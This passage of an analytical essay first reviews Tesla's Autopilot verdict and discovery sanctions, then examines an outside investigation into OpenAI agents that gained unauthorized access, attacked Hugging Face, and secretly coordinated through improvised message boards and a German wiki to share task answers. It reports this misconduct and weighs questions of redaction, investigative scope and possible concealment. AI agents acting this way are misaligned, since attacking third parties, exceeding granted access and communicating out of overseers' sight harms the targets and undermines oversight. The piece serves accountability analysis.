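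Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it proved that McGee had time to react. This reverses the economists' argument, since if a holder would gladly show a good record, its failure to do so suggests that it didn't know it had the record.

The argument works only if Tesla would have considered the snapshot favorable before the plaintiffs found it, and the plaintiffs thought it damaged the company. A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Smith used the video to blame McGee for not watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer used it to show that the car had not warned that the road was ending. Since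 both sides could use the video, its contents alone don't show whether Tesla had a motive to hide the data.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled on sanctions in April 2025, under the part of Rule 37 that deals with disobeying discovery orders. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data, and called its failure to find and produce the data negligent. The plaintiffs had asked for a default judgment or a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused both, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data and more than three months to prepare for trial. Bloom did order Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot and the video.

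In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, with another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial and called the dispute over the data "irrelevant" in its motion. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. The award doesn't show whether the jurors treated Tesla's conduct as evidence about Autopilot or as something to punish.

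Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and several other groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December.

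Electrek seems to mix up two cases when it also writes that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes an order of 23 October 2025, made under Florida's state court rules, which found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023. Tesla had produced about 5,200 pages in March 2025 without the reports the other side wanted, then 123,000 pages of reports and other test material in July. The finding is a reason to check Tesla's statements about its records carefully, but it doesn't show that the company hid the Key Largo snapshot.

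### What a redaction statement covers

OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators see its records of the Hugging Face incident, on terms agreed on 29 July 2026. Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. For example, the report marks where part of one agent's name and a detail about the size of the transcripts were removed.

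A reader can't see an unmarked removal, so the investigators put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page. According to it, apart from the marked removals, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and rejected every way of describing it, the investigators would have had to change the statement.

Such a statement can be strong evidence because the authors know what the company removed. Suppose companies make important unmarked removals in 10% of similar reports, and authors recognise 90% of these cases and give a clean statement in all others. A clean statement then lowers the chance of an important unmarked removal from 10% to about 1%. It would be much weaker evidence if the authors felt pressure to give it anyway.

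The statement relies on the investigators' judgment of what was important. It doesn't cover changes other than redactions. In response to OpenAI's feedback, the investigators also made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The statement also doesn't cover records they never received. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had to ask the company for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves.

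### What the agreed scope left out

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. They covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed, which OpenAI had asked to include. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the server that later hosted the message board, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred then. The transcripts support the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope.

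Several other subjects were out of scope:

- the agents' use of improvised message boards during training, which had begun in May
- the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a broader pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked

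If investigators weren't asked to look for an event, its absence from their report has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Their silence therefore doesn't show that agents attacked no other targets through the board. A footnote in the report mentions that researchers had described a general tendency to create such boards, but the investigators didn't examine that tendency.

Nine days after the report came out, the public learned of another case. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI agents using a dormant German programming wiki to exchange answers to research tasks. Most of the activity took place between 24 May and 22 June, before the investigation's start date. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after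 Reuters reported it.

A narrow scope is stronger evidence of concealment if the company knew what it left out. The researchers who discovered the wiki activity found that it stopped abruptly after visits connected to OpenAI, and inferred that OpenAI staff had probably noticed it. If they were right, at least some people at OpenAI knew about the activity before the company agreed on the investigation's terms. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the activity. The investigation was about the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's reasons for the investigation's dates would also make sense if nobody there had known about the wiki.

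According to Reuters, as quoted by Willison, four people familiar with the matter said efforts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison calls this denial narrow. It doesn't address resistance from outside the legal team, and "the incident" may not include the wider pattern that some staff wanted to examine. But Willison also doubts that a cover-up would make sense, since the evidence was on public websites.

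### Criticism of the terms and OpenAI's position

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, argues that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compares the task to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Wildeford is right that time was short, as the investigators had only six days on site. The comparison with destroyed wreckage is too strong, because they received more than a thousand raw transcripts, and OpenAI had encrypted the main model, not destroyed it.

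David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR get access only at OpenAI's discretion and want to keep the company's goodwill. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* makes the same argument but praises the investigators' work and blames only OpenAI for the restrictions.

Wijk and colleagues partly confirm this concern. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Because they had a reason to soften criticism and no reason to invent it, readers can trust a finding that embarrassed OpenAI more than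 the absence of one.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, which is some evidence that it was not planning to hide the incident. A company that mainly wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit. However, this evidence concerns only the attack on Hugging Face, and a company could be open about an incident the public already knows about while staying silent about others.

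Congressman Pat Ryan says that OpenAI refused to answer when he and Congressman Greg Casar wrote to it after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Refusing to answer a direct question is usually more informative than not volunteering information. A company that had checked and found no other cases would have had good reason to say so. But a cautious company might refuse if it hadn't finished checking, or if its lawyers advised against answering any such questions.

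OpenAI says the wiki incident was misalignment similar to examples it had already disclosed, and that the AI industry has no standard for reporting such events. In September 2026, it said it was developing a framework for reporting incidents found in training, testing and use, and that it planned to publish the framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

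A reporting standard would make missing reports easier to interpret. If a company had to publish every incident of a defined kind within 15 days, the lack of a report would mean it had found no such incident, was late, or had broken the rule. Under a voluntary framework, it might also have decided that an incident wasn't worth reporting. Serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act are normally due within 15 days, but the public may never see them. The European Commission confirmed it had received one from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.
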